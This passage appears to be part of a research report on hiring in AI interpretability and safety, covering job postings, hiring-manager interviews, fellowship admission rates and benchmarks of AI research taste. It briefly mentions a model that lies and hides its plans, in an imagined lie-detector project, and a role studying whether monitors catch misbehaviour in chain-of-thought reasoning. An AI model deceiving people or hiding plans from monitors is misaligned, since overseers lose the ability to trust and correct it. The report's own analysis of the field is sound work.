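Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the open roles on several labs' own career pages in early March 2026 for the research organisation Epoch AI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. On the job board, by contrast, 39% of Anthropic's postings had the research tag. The two methods differ, and the board's figure covers three years, but most of the gap probably comes from the board leaving out sales jobs.

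Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety or interpretability, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of all research openings at OpenAI. The company's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its list, so it listed about 700 roles, roughly 50 of them in research.

An undated OpenAI job list has 886 vacancies. Fifteen are "Researcher" posts in the company's Alignment or Safety Systems groups, and one of the fifteen mentions interpretability. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed three interpretability roles, for a research engineer, a research scientist and a research manager, though the last was only an "expression of interest".

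These counts are too small to be counts of jobs. As Denain and Hutcheson note, one "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. The field adds an estimated 26 interpretability posts a year, based on McAleese's figures, and could fill them through a few advertisements that stay up for months. Anthropic's advertisement for a research scientist was on its list in April and on another site in July. The team may have been hiring continually, or it may have struggled to find anyone suitable.

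Employers also fill posts without advertising them. Some run closed hiring rounds, and mentors recommend fellows to people they know. Candidates who get jobs this way may not match the published requirements.

### Whether evaluations dominate safety hiring

The operator of a job-tracking website argued in a 2026 forum post that hiring in AI safety had shifted sharply towards evaluations, red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave before release) and preparedness for dangerous capabilities. The operator had spent a few months reading the career pages of labs, think tanks and research organisations, but gave no counts or comparison with an earlier period, and also used the post to promote the tracker. If the shift is real, interpretability trainees would benefit from learning to build evaluations.

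Neither of the larger datasets can confirm the shift, because both spread evaluation work across several categories. The job board sorts postings by skill, and Epoch AI's study sorts them by business function. The lists of vacancies are more useful, but they only show which jobs were open on one date.

Evaluations are somewhat more common than interpretability in the hiring lists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they don't dominate. Of the 15 safety researcher posts on OpenAI's list, two have evaluations in the title and one has interpretability. Another two posts elsewhere on the list are for red-teaming. In April, Anthropic had three research openings on its Frontier Red Team and three in interpretability. In July, Google DeepMind named five hiring priorities for its safety team. Interpretability was one of them, and the closest to evaluations was "alignment stress testing".

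The claim is stronger for government. The UK AI Security Institute, whose technical staff McAleese counts under evaluations, placed 6% of the postings in the three-year analysis. The claim is also easier to defend with a broader definition. The forum post included misuse prevention and regulatory compliance among the growing specialities, and OpenAI alone had many openings in its Trust & Safety group. Few of those jobs would suit someone who wants to research model internals.

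Some jobs also involve evaluation work that their titles don't mention. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* role involves studying whether people and automated monitors can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. The job includes building evaluations, and OpenAI welcomes candidates with a background in interpretability. It wants people who aren't "committed to only one methodological lens". An interpretability trainee who can also design good tests has a plausible route into this kind of work.

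### What interpretability advertisements ask for

This section uses six job advertisements. Two are for Anthropic's interpretability team, *Research Engineer, Interpretability* and *Research Scientist, Interpretability* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) covers the whole safety team, so its requirements are not specific to interpretability. The others are OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), the startup Goodfire's *Research Scientist*, and Stanford University's *Interpretability Research Engineer (1 Year Fixed Term)*, which has closed.

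| Job | Experience | Engineering skill | Research record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer | 5–10+ years building software | highly proficient in at least one language, productive in Python | some empirical AI research |
| Anthropic, research scientist | depends on seniority | Python | strong record in any field, plus some interpretability work |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | 3 years in software, machine-learning engineering or research | training large models preferred | experience working with research teams; safety research preferred |
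| OpenAI, researcher | 2+ years of research engineering | Python or similar | PhD or research experience; background in safety, interpretability or something close |
| Goodfire, research scientist | at least 2 years | Python and a machine-learning library such as PyTorch | PhD or equivalent; interpretability preferred |
| Stanford, research engineer | bachelor's degree plus 3 years | PyTorch and computing clusters desired | strong grasp of interpretability methods desired |

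A three-month fellowship project can provide the interpretability experience listed in this table. A fellow who has written a paper with a partner has done some interpretability work, contributed to empirical AI research and used Python throughout. Google DeepMind advertised for almost exactly this background when it was forming its applied interpretability team, describing the ideal candidate as someone with machine-learning engineering experience and "some hands-on experience" of interpretability research on language models.

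Even a fellow who goes on to a 12-month extension has only about 15 months of research experience, less than the two years that OpenAI and Goodfire ask for. Fellows also struggle to show that they can work at a lab's scale. One sample project for Anthropic's research engineers is a pipeline that collects petabytes of activations (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), while a typical fellow studies a small public model on a computing budget of $24,000.

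Interpretability training is therefore most useful to people who already meet the other requirements. A physicist with a strong publication record could spend three months on an interpretability project and then meet every research requirement in Anthropic's advertisement for a scientist, but a new graduate with the same project would not. This matters for the estimate of about three new trainees per opening, because only qualified job-seekers count towards an oversupply. If employers applied these requirements strictly, many of those trainees would be unqualified, and the lab posts could be hard to fill even while beginners were looking for work.

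Employers probably don't apply their listed requirements strictly. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some of the qualifications, and Google DeepMind hired Josh Engels before he had finished his PhD. Anthropic's fellowship is open to promising people "regardless of previous experience", and over 35% of its past fellows have joined the company full-time. Some of those fellows may already have had years of engineering or research experience, but Anthropic had also seen them work before hiring them. Applicants whose work an employer hasn't seen probably have to come closer to meeting the written requirements.

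### How Anthropic's requirements have changed since 2024

In an April 2024 version of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advertisement, Anthropic asked for "significant software engineering experience" and an interest in learning about interpretability research, but did not ask for a research record. It wanted engineers because of progress on superposition, the main obstacle to understanding language models. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron rarely has one clear meaning. Anthropic thought this had changed from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge", because the team had a method that seemed to work and needed to run it on much larger models.

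In the later advertisement, Anthropic still asks for engineering experience, but specifies 5–10 years or more where it previously said "significant". It now also looks for some experience of empirical AI research. The company may have raised its requirements, or only spelled out what it always expected.

The research engineer's duties have changed too. In 2024, they included developing methods for reverse-engineering models. That duty is now in the research scientist's advertisement, while engineers build tools that help other teams apply interpretability to safety. A newcomer hoping to start in engineering and move into research would now find the two advertised jobs further apart. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Anthropic expects everyone on the team to write code and run experiments.

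In August 2026, Anthropic added a job that requires no research experience, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*. The engineer would build secure systems in which researchers can experiment directly on the company's most advanced models. The main requirement is significant experience running large software systems. The job adds to the size of an interpretability team but isn't an opening for most people who trained in interpretability, so the team's headcount overstates the demand for them.

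The requirements in these advertisements are probably more up to date than their descriptions of the research. In July 2026, Anthropic still described a study of Claude Haiku 3.5, a model several generations old, as its most recent work, and complete reverse-engineering as its overall goal. Lindsey's account of the team's priorities suggests that a new recruit would spend more time on immediate safety problems. People who want to do the older kind of work may also find it at Google, outside DeepMind, where the *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects* role is on a team that studies the basic science of how language models compute. It is unclear whether McAleese's table or Arb Research's estimate for Google DeepMind includes this team.

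## Interviews with hiring managers: what they say they need

In four studies since 2024, interviewers have asked people who hire in AI safety why so many capable applicants fail to get jobs. Job advertisements list what employers want but don't explain these rejections. All four studies cover the field as a whole, so the few remarks from interpretability teams deserve extra weight.

### The four studies

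The most detailed interview study is *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which yams (a forum pseudonym), Jones and colleagues published for MATS in May 2024. They held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes in the winter and spring of that year. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. All spoke anonymously, and the published text is a "distilled consensus", so readers can't tell how many interviewees supported a given finding.

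MATS ran another round of interviews in the last quarter of 2025 for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. John Teichman did all 23, mostly with team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. MATS describes the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

Earlier in 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on the risks of advanced AI. It asked whom they planned to hire, how newcomers could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is a short newsletter that summarises the answers without giving percentages.

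The smallest study is *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, an undated post by BlueDot, which teaches introductory courses on AI safety. BlueDot spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, all at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. The post's example candidates are composites, and it ends by promoting one of BlueDot's courses.

The samples add up to more than a hundred people, but they surely overlap, since McAleese found only about 70 technical safety organisations in the whole field. The interviewers also had interests of their own. MATS trains the candidates, chose whom to interview, and ends its late-2025 study with an appeal for donations. Zurek warned in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that, apart from the material on grantmaking, her review relied heavily on MATS and its co-director Ryan Kidd. The MATS findings that go against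 its own interests are easier to believe, such as the complaint that three-month fellowships are too short to show who can work independently.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. An imaginary interpretability project shows how they differ. Suppose a group wants to know whether a language model that gives a false answer is mistaken or lying.

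A *connector* creates the research agenda by turning the group's worry into something it can test. For example, she argues that a lying model must represent the true answer somewhere in its activations while it writes the false one, whereas a mistaken model need not. She then works out what a lie detector would have to find, and why that would matter for a model that hides its plans.

An *iterator* does the testing. He writes prompts that make a model lie, trains a probe on its activations, and discovers that the probe responds to the word "pretend" rather than to lying. He rewrites the prompts and has a new result by evening. After a few months, he can often guess how an experiment will turn out and knows which one to run next.

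By now seven people are working on the detector. Two of them have built the same dataset without realising it, and another has been stuck for two weeks. An *amplifier* knows enough about the research to notice these problems and is good enough with people to resolve them. She meets everyone weekly, decides who gets to use the computing cluster, and explains the results to the engineers who might use the detector.

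Experienced researchers often combine the types. yams and colleagues classify Neel Nanda as an iterator, along with Chris Olah, who recruited him to Anthropic's interpretability team.

In early 2024, most employers wanted iterators above all.

| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | iterators | amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | iterators | machine-learning engineers |
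| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | amplifiers | iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | iterators | connectors |

The labs had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to clear it. A small organisation usually existed to pursue one connector's idea, so it had little use for another connector. Organisations began to need managers at around 20 staff. Universities also wanted mostly iterators, though they valued connectors more than the labs or small organisations did.

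One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A connector with a good idea may be most useful at an organisation that doesn't exist yet. MATS said it had deliberately left out the needs of new organisations.

In late 2025, MATS still found a strong preference for iterators, but most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Demand for amplifiers was also growing. MATS didn't break these answers down by type of employer, so the table has no late-2025 equivalent.

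In January 2026, however, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that employers rarely hire connectors, because the good ones already lead organisations. He predicted that amplifiers would be the most sought-after type within a year or two. Either way, iterators would lose their lead. That matters for interpretability trainees, because running experiments on a mentor's agenda is iterator work, and MATS decided in 2024 to favour iterators in its admissions.

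None of these forecasts has much of a track record. In 2024, the interviewees' predictions about future needs differed. When a reader asked how well the first study had held up, the second study's author replied that MATS had not formally checked.

### Why organisations with money hire so few juniors

The interviewees from late 2025 said a shortage of supervisors was limiting hiring. MATS reported that growing too quickly can overwhelm an organisation's senior staff, so even organisations that could afford more people hire only those who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction.

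Beginners lose out because they need more supervision. Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week for supervision, and a promising beginner needs three hours while an experienced hire needs one. The researcher can take on three beginners or ten experienced people, so a beginner has to look exceptionally promising to be worth the time that three experienced hires would take.

Managers at the labs were already stretched. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some people at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 others, and that someone on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18. A manager who spent an entire 40-hour week on 18 reports would have about two hours for each. Kidd also said that the Anthropic team was tripling in size every year. If a team of 10 grows to 30 in a year, two-thirds of its members are new, and some of them will soon have to lead the others. Labs therefore have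 good reason to ask whether a candidate could become a manager, which is a bad sign for anyone who has just finished a first research project.

The most direct evidence from an interpretability team is a 2024 comment on the study by yams and colleagues, in which a member of Anthropic's team disagreed that labs needed iterators most. The team regarded managers as its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. It had struggled to find people with research or engineering experience who also enjoyed managing and were enthusiastic about its agenda. MATS replied that the two accounts were compatible, because one new manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators.

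At that rate, employing the roughly 85 people in the low estimate of new interpretability trainees for 2026 would take 9 to 17 extra managers. That would be a lot to find in one year, since McAleese counted only 122 full-time equivalents at interpretability organisations in 2025.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the team had 17 people in April 2024, had hired 10 during 2023, and expected to grow substantially into 2025. It is unclear whether growth then slowed. If Nanda was right that the team had 25 or more people by July 2025, it may have added as few as eight in 15 months, a slower pace than in 2023, which a shortage of managers could explain. McAleese's figure of 40 for September 2025 would mean that growth did not slow.

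The same update estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Comparing that with McAleese's 122 gives 72 new positions in 17 months, or about 51 a year. This is about twice the 26 a year that 21% growth implies, and would mean fewer than two new trainees for each new post instead of three. Some of the increase must come from McAleese's broader definition, which includes whole organisations and other kinds of interpretability, so 51 is probably too high.

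The supervision bottleneck amounts to an oversupply only if the juniors whom employers turn away are qualified. MATS's late-2025 study suggests that some are, since it describes "talented junior researchers" whom organisations lack the capacity to develop. Kidd described the hiring managers' view as "We have the money", but "people are not at our bar", which sounds more like a shortage of qualified applicants. Both kinds of applicant probably exist, and nobody has counted how many there are of each.

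A lack of approved posts can limit hiring, as can a lack of supervision. Some large organisations told MATS that they had room for more people but couldn't get approval to hire them.

Poor recruitment may also play a part. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that hiring staff often lack recruitment expertise and a clear standard for a good candidate, so they avoid risks and favour people they already know. Zurek said that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. An organisation that can't tell which juniors will need little help may reject all of them.

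### Research taste

In its late-2025 study, MATS calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It considers keeping a project to a sensible size part of research taste.

Slow feedback on research decisions is a particular problem in a fellowship. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether code works, whereas the design of an experiment can take days or weeks to judge. In 12 weeks, a trainee therefore gets constant feedback on code, feedback on perhaps a dozen experiments, and feedback on at most one choice of project, or none if the mentor chose it.

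Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first, and to rely on a mentor's while they learn skills that come more quickly. This is a sensible way to learn, but it means a fellow can finish a good paper without having made its most important decisions. Fellowships do teach some taste at the level of single experiments. Interpretability may be fairly good practice for this, because exploration often takes up more than half of a project, and the researcher has to decide what to look at before having a clear hypothesis.

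Taste is also hard for employers to recognise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals and estimated how often they agreed on which of two was better. The estimate was 53% before the researchers discussed the proposals and, for judgements in which they were strongly confident, 68% afterwards. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but some was about whether a technique would work. If experienced researchers disagree this much, a candidate with good taste could easily fail an interview with one of them and pass with another.

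### Independence

The hiring managers BlueDot interviewed wanted people who can "own and lead work independently", and were open to candidates with a track record from outside AI safety. Those MATS interviewed said much the same, and complained that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

Fellowships vary in how much independence they demand. Nanda selects people who can already work fairly autonomously, and he often doesn't read their code. He has eight fellows in four pairs, and his meetings with them take six hours a week, which he described as one evening. His fellows get more practice at working alone than they would with a mentor who checked everything, but he picked them partly because they needed less of that practice.

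The extension phase is a better test because its 6 to 12 additional months leave time for a second project, chosen by the fellow. A PhD is a better test still. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a PhD can be the best place to learn to set a new agenda because students have so much freedom and so little support. He said some people thrive on this and others are miserable, and he advises students to leave early for a good research job.

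The interviewees disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer before hiring them. Others preferred four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would reduce research output. Short trials would help employers find people who already work independently, but would do little to help anyone become more independent.

### Research, engineering and production work

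Nanda said frontier labs care most about research and engineering skills, and prefer candidates who can prove they have done research. Interpretability fellowships are well suited to providing that proof. He called a paper "a portable credential" because a good one counts whether its author wrote it at a famous university or alone on a grant.

When Nanda talks about engineering, he means the skill of working in a lab's shared codebase, including knowing when to investigate a problem in depth and when to leave a component alone, rather than solving the short puzzles common in coding interviews. He thinks this skill is hard to learn outside a technology company. In 2024, yams and colleagues reported that many developers would "risk drowning" in a lab's code.

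Fellowships rarely teach people to work in a shared codebase. Small interpretability experiments call for quick, untidy code in an interactive notebook, which is good for trying ideas but poor preparation for that work. The late-2025 interviewees suggested giving fellows access to a large codebase, where they would submit changes for others to review. Nanda said that an outstanding researcher can make up for weak engineering, but few people are outstanding after one paper.

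MATS also distinguished two kinds of safety job at the labs. People in research roles test new ideas, while those in production roles add the successful ones to the models customers use, without making those models worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Labs fill production roles largely from their own engineering staff, and nobody outside a lab can practise the work.

Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example of an interpretability technique that would be hard to introduce in Gemini. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude's activations, which produced a version that kept bringing up the bridge. If Google wanted to do the same with the concept of being ethical in Gemini, the extra arithmetic would be trivial. But engineers would have to change the highly optimised code that runs the model, and everyone else who depends on that code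 would have to check that it still worked. A separate program that only reads the model's text would be much easier to introduce.

Nanda listed four things that decide whether a lab will adopt a safety technique: whether it works, what side effects it has, how much it costs to run and how hard it is to install. A fellow's paper usually covers the first. It could also cover some of the second, for example by measuring how often a detector of harmful requests flags ordinary ones, which Nanda says papers often fail to check. Doing this would make it easier for a lab to take the fellow seriously.

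### Management

Interviewees and commentators mention management more consistently than any other gap. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says that many people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. Barnes put chiefs of staff first among the people the 38 leaders found hard to hire.

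Opinions differ on how much research experience managers need. According to 80,000 Hours, a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that excellent people managers with the necessary research experience are very hard to find. Several growing organisations in the 2024 study had looked for someone with both research vision and management skill. They found that people with strong visions tended to be bad at compromise, and settled for management skill.

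Employers can make team leadership posts easier to fill by splitting the technical and management work between two people. Anthropic's job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability* describes a technical lead paired with a manager who by default looks after people and projects. An experienced manager from another industry could plausibly do the management job, and each one hired might open several posts for interpretability researchers.

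A fellowship builds very little management skill, because fellows don't manage anyone. Working in a pair teaches some cooperation, and a fellow who stays for an extension may help newcomers informally. Some researchers learn to manage on the job. Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to do his own research, and took over the interpretability team a few months later when its leader stepped down. People can only learn this way once they have a research job, so it doesn't help those who are trying to get one.

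### References from known researchers

Supervision is scarce and a bad hire wastes it, so employers want strong evidence before they commit. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 most trusted having worked with a candidate themselves, followed by the word of a colleague whose judgement they knew. They gave these more weight than interviews, credentials or even publications. Like Nanda, they put little trust in ordinary academic references.

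This is the gap that a good fellowship fills best, because the mentor watches the fellow work for months. Interviewees suggested that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation of their research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows from different mentors, although mentors who want their fellows to find jobs might still rate them generously.

A reference improves a candidate's chances against other applicants but doesn't create a job. It also helps only if the employer knows the mentor. Two people with equally good papers could have very different prospects if one worked with Nanda and the other with someone few employers have heard of, and self-taught candidates are worse off than either. Barnes's respondents recommended publishing work and attending events, which is probably the best alternative for candidates without a well-known mentor.

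### How AI changes the demand for juniors

The organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They had noticed that senior engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed AI-written code that someone later had to rewrite. Seniors could spot the bad design and ask for something better.

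The study's author said in a comment that the labs still wanted iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. They were starting to look for people who combined an iterator's speed with a connector's ideas, or for iterators with exceptional research taste. The move towards senior staff showed in vacancies by June 2026, when AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) classed only 6% of 69 open roles as accessible to people early in their careers.

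Newer evidence suggests that the forecast of two to five years may have been too slow. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. In each run, the model proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent coded and ran it, and the model read the results and proposed the next one. Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each problem, used the same agent and had the same budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip.

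The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem. It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

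An iterator's core task is choosing the next experiment based on the last result, which is also the part of research taste that a fellowship has time to teach. So the skill a new interpretability trainee is most likely to have learned is one that a model can now perform cheaply, at least on some problems.

The comparison with interpretability is imperfect. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with a clear score, and they don't list interpretability among their subjects. In interpretability, it is often hard to decide what would count as an explanation. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical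 runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The habit of distrusting one's own results, which Nanda considers especially important in mechanistic interpretability, therefore still has some value.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models problems to solve, so they didn't test whether the models could pick a problem worth solving. They found no truly new component in a sample of 540 model solutions, but they found none in the human experts' solutions either.

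In 2026, people still seemed better than models at choosing what to work on. Baig and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 cases where researchers had expressed a clear preference. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank small experiments based on seven papers about language processing. The experiments they ranked first were better than a random pick, but not demonstrably better than the ones they had written first.

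These results fit the late-2025 interviewees' belief that taste in problems would keep its value longest. They also make the supervision problem worse. Juniors have traditionally developed taste by running experiments for someone else, and an employer who can have a model run those experiments has less reason to pay a beginner to learn. But a beginner with good AI tools might finish several projects in the time one used to take and find out sooner which ideas were good. Kidd thought young people might even have an edge because they are more used to the newest tools.

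### Whether anyone complained of too many interpretability researchers

No manager in the published accounts of the four studies complains of a surplus of interpretability researchers. The only group yams and colleagues thought might be oversupplied was inexperienced connectors. Funders of independent research told them that talented applicants were plentiful, but complained of too many speculative new agendas. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours mentioned interpretability as an area with a lot of money available for people who want to found companies.

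The closest thing to such a complaint comes from Nanda, who hires for an interpretability team. Wiblin's summary of another interview with him gives reasons why mechanistic interpretability is "probably too popular relative to other alignment research", followed by reasons why the field still needs people. Nanda's point was about how safety researchers should divide themselves between subjects, and it could be true even if every interpretability trainee had a job.

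A reader of the 2024 study raised the possibility of a surplus, suggesting that if 100 people already worked on interpretability, newcomers would find the easy discoveries gone. A MATS co-author disagreed and thought the field could absorb far more than 100 people before the easy discoveries ran out. Some interviewees had said they wanted 50 more iterators, along with 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. But the co-author also thought that five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would achieve more in mechanistic interpretability than 30 iterators. By that reasoning, the problem is the mix of people, and training more iterators without finding anyone to manage them would make the mix worse.

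The managers' failure to mention a surplus is only weak evidence against one. The interviewers asked what was hard to find, so a manager with 200 good applicants for one interpretability post had no particular reason to mention them. A surplus doesn't hurt such a manager and may help. Rejected applicants would notice it, but none of the four studies set out to interview them.

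## Admission rates, pay and research quality: whether standards fell

A surplus of trained people should raise the bar for both training places and jobs. A programme with 100 places can admit the top 10% of 1,000 applicants, or the top 5% of 2,000. Employers can also be more selective when more people apply. Research quality could fall, however, because a fellow who needs a paper to stand out has a reason to choose a quick project and skip a check that might undermine the result.

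### How hard it is to get in

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 15% in winter 2023–24. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS's latest programme had accepted 4% to 5% of those who filled in the first form, or 6.5% to 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, and that cohort's 98 fellows were 6.7% of those applicants. MATS staff put the rate among everyone who started an application at 4.3%, which implies that about 2,280 people started one (98 ÷ 0.043) and more than a third of them didn't finish.

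For summer 2026, MATS began to screen applicants centrally before mentors saw them. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 passed this screening and 126 received offers, which is 5.7% of all applicants but 16% of those who reached the mentors. *Stream–applicant matching*, a MATS paper, instead gives 1,059 applicants at the mentor stage, which would lower the 16% to 12%. It also reports that 108 people accepted their offers. Neither percentage means that the programme became easier to enter than when the rate was 7%, because the screening had already removed the weaker applicants.

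Kidd thought Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 2% of applicants. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek wrote that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%, citing her own unpublished research.

These rates make it look harder to get into the field than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to five fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 150 people, or 15%, get in somewhere.

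A programme can have a low admission rate and still have empty places. Zurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that their selectors would rather leave a place empty than lower their standards. In winter 2023–24, by contrast, MATS was short of money and mentors' time, and thought the people it narrowly rejected were generally quite talented.

### Applicants and positions over three years

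Kidd said applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field was growing by 25%. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical staff was 21%. If applications grow by a factor *a* each year and positions by a factor *g*, applicants per position grow by a factor of (*a* ÷ *g*)³ in three years. The table starts from an arbitrary ten applicants per position.

| Year | Applications × 1.4, positions × 1.25 | Applications × 1.7, positions × 1.21 |
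|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 27.7 |

So competition would rise by 40% in the mildest case and nearly triple in the most severe. Applicants per new opening would rise by the same proportions, because openings grow as fast as the field when the field's growth rate is steady.

Kidd's range may be too high. Completed applications for the summer cohorts rose from 1,184 in 2024 to 2,210 in 2026, which is 37% a year. Even that may be an overestimate, because the 2026 figure seems to include everyone who completed the first stage under the new process, while the 1,454 for 2025 appears to include only people who finished every stage. If so, the number of first-stage applicants fell slightly, from about 2,280 in 2025 to 2,203 in 2026.

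Advertising also affects these numbers. Kidd said BlueDot's applications were growing by about 370% a year, probably because of its marketing, and that MATS had only just started to advertise. More applications could just mean that more people had heard of the programme.

The number of MATS fellows matters more for the job market than the number of applicants, because most applicants never become trained job-seekers. MATS's summer cohort grew from 31 fellows in 2022 to about 108 in 2026, or 37% a year. At that pace, the number of new fellows per position would rise by roughly 30% to 45% in three years, not counting the third cohort that MATS added in 2026. Competition would grow more slowly among fellows than among applicants, but fellows have already spent months training.

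### Whether the fellows got weaker

A programme can reject a larger share of applicants and still admit weaker people if the new applicants are worse or the selectors judge ability poorly. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026, compares mentors' ratings of fellows in four cohorts. Each rating is the average of four marks out of ten, for skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims.

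| Cohort | Ratings | Mean | Share rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| January 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

There is no sign of a decline. (The same analysis lists 87 people whose latest cohort was January 2026, so that cohort was well above the minimum of 54 used earlier to estimate the number of fellows in 2026.)

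Much stiffer competition hardly raised the ratings because applications are a weak guide to performance. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, admitting the top 5% instead of the top 10% raises the average score of those admitted by about 0.3 standard deviations. In three cohorts, MATS found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The expected gain in performance is therefore 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, or a similar number of points on the ten-point scale, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between cohorts. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because MATS could measure it only among people it had admitted.

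Applicants' scores on a standard coding test, a popular filter, helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them.

Stable ratings are only modest evidence of stable quality. Mentors tended to give a fellow similar marks on all four measures, which suggests that they were rating their general impression of the fellow. The mentors also changed between cohorts, and any mentor who graded fellows relative to each other would have given about the same average even if the whole cohort had been better or worse.

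One critic thought it obvious that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and said that half of fellows could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten human existence. MATS staff replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen consistently. The four averages above don't show a consistent rise, so they support neither side fully. The two sides also used different standards, since the critic cared mainly about whether fellows understood the danger, while MATS's mentors increasingly wanted people who could run machine-learning experiments well.

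One person who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly. They recalled more very impressive people in the earlier cohort, but also more very incompetent ones. If that is right, average quality could have stayed flat or even risen while the programme produced fewer outstanding researchers. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the first cohorts had used up a backlog of people who had cared about AI safety for years. That would have changed who applied, regardless of how many jobs were available.

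In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that growth need not lower the average quality of researchers, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. He also thought a larger field would do more good even if the average fell.

### What mentors thought fellows could achieve

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve in the next year if they wanted to. Mentors rated 56 of the 63 fellows. They thought 43 (77%) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from a lab's safety team, and nine (16%) could found a new safety research organisation.

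Mentors were judging ability rather than predicting outcomes, and they had a reason to think well of people they had chosen. The ratings also cover every research topic, although 44% of that cohort worked on interpretability.

The May 2026 analysis by MATS offers a rough check. It includes 51 people whose latest placement was in that cohort or its extension, and about 33 of them (65%) had at least one publication. That is below the mentors' 77%, even though these people had two years instead of one and the count wasn't limited to first-author papers at top conferences. The gap doesn't prove the mentors wrong, because some people may not have tried to publish and the 51 exclude fellows who returned for a later cohort.

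The forecast about lab jobs looks worse. In late 2024, about ten months after the ratings, MATS followed up 18 fellows from the same cohort's extension phase. If 41% could have got an offer from a lab's safety team, that would be about seven of them. But MATS found no clear case of anyone who had aimed for a frontier lab and got in. The 18 exclude anyone who went straight into a job without an extension, and some of the 18 may have turned down offers. Even so, the mentors probably underestimated the bar for a lab job, or it rose during 2024.

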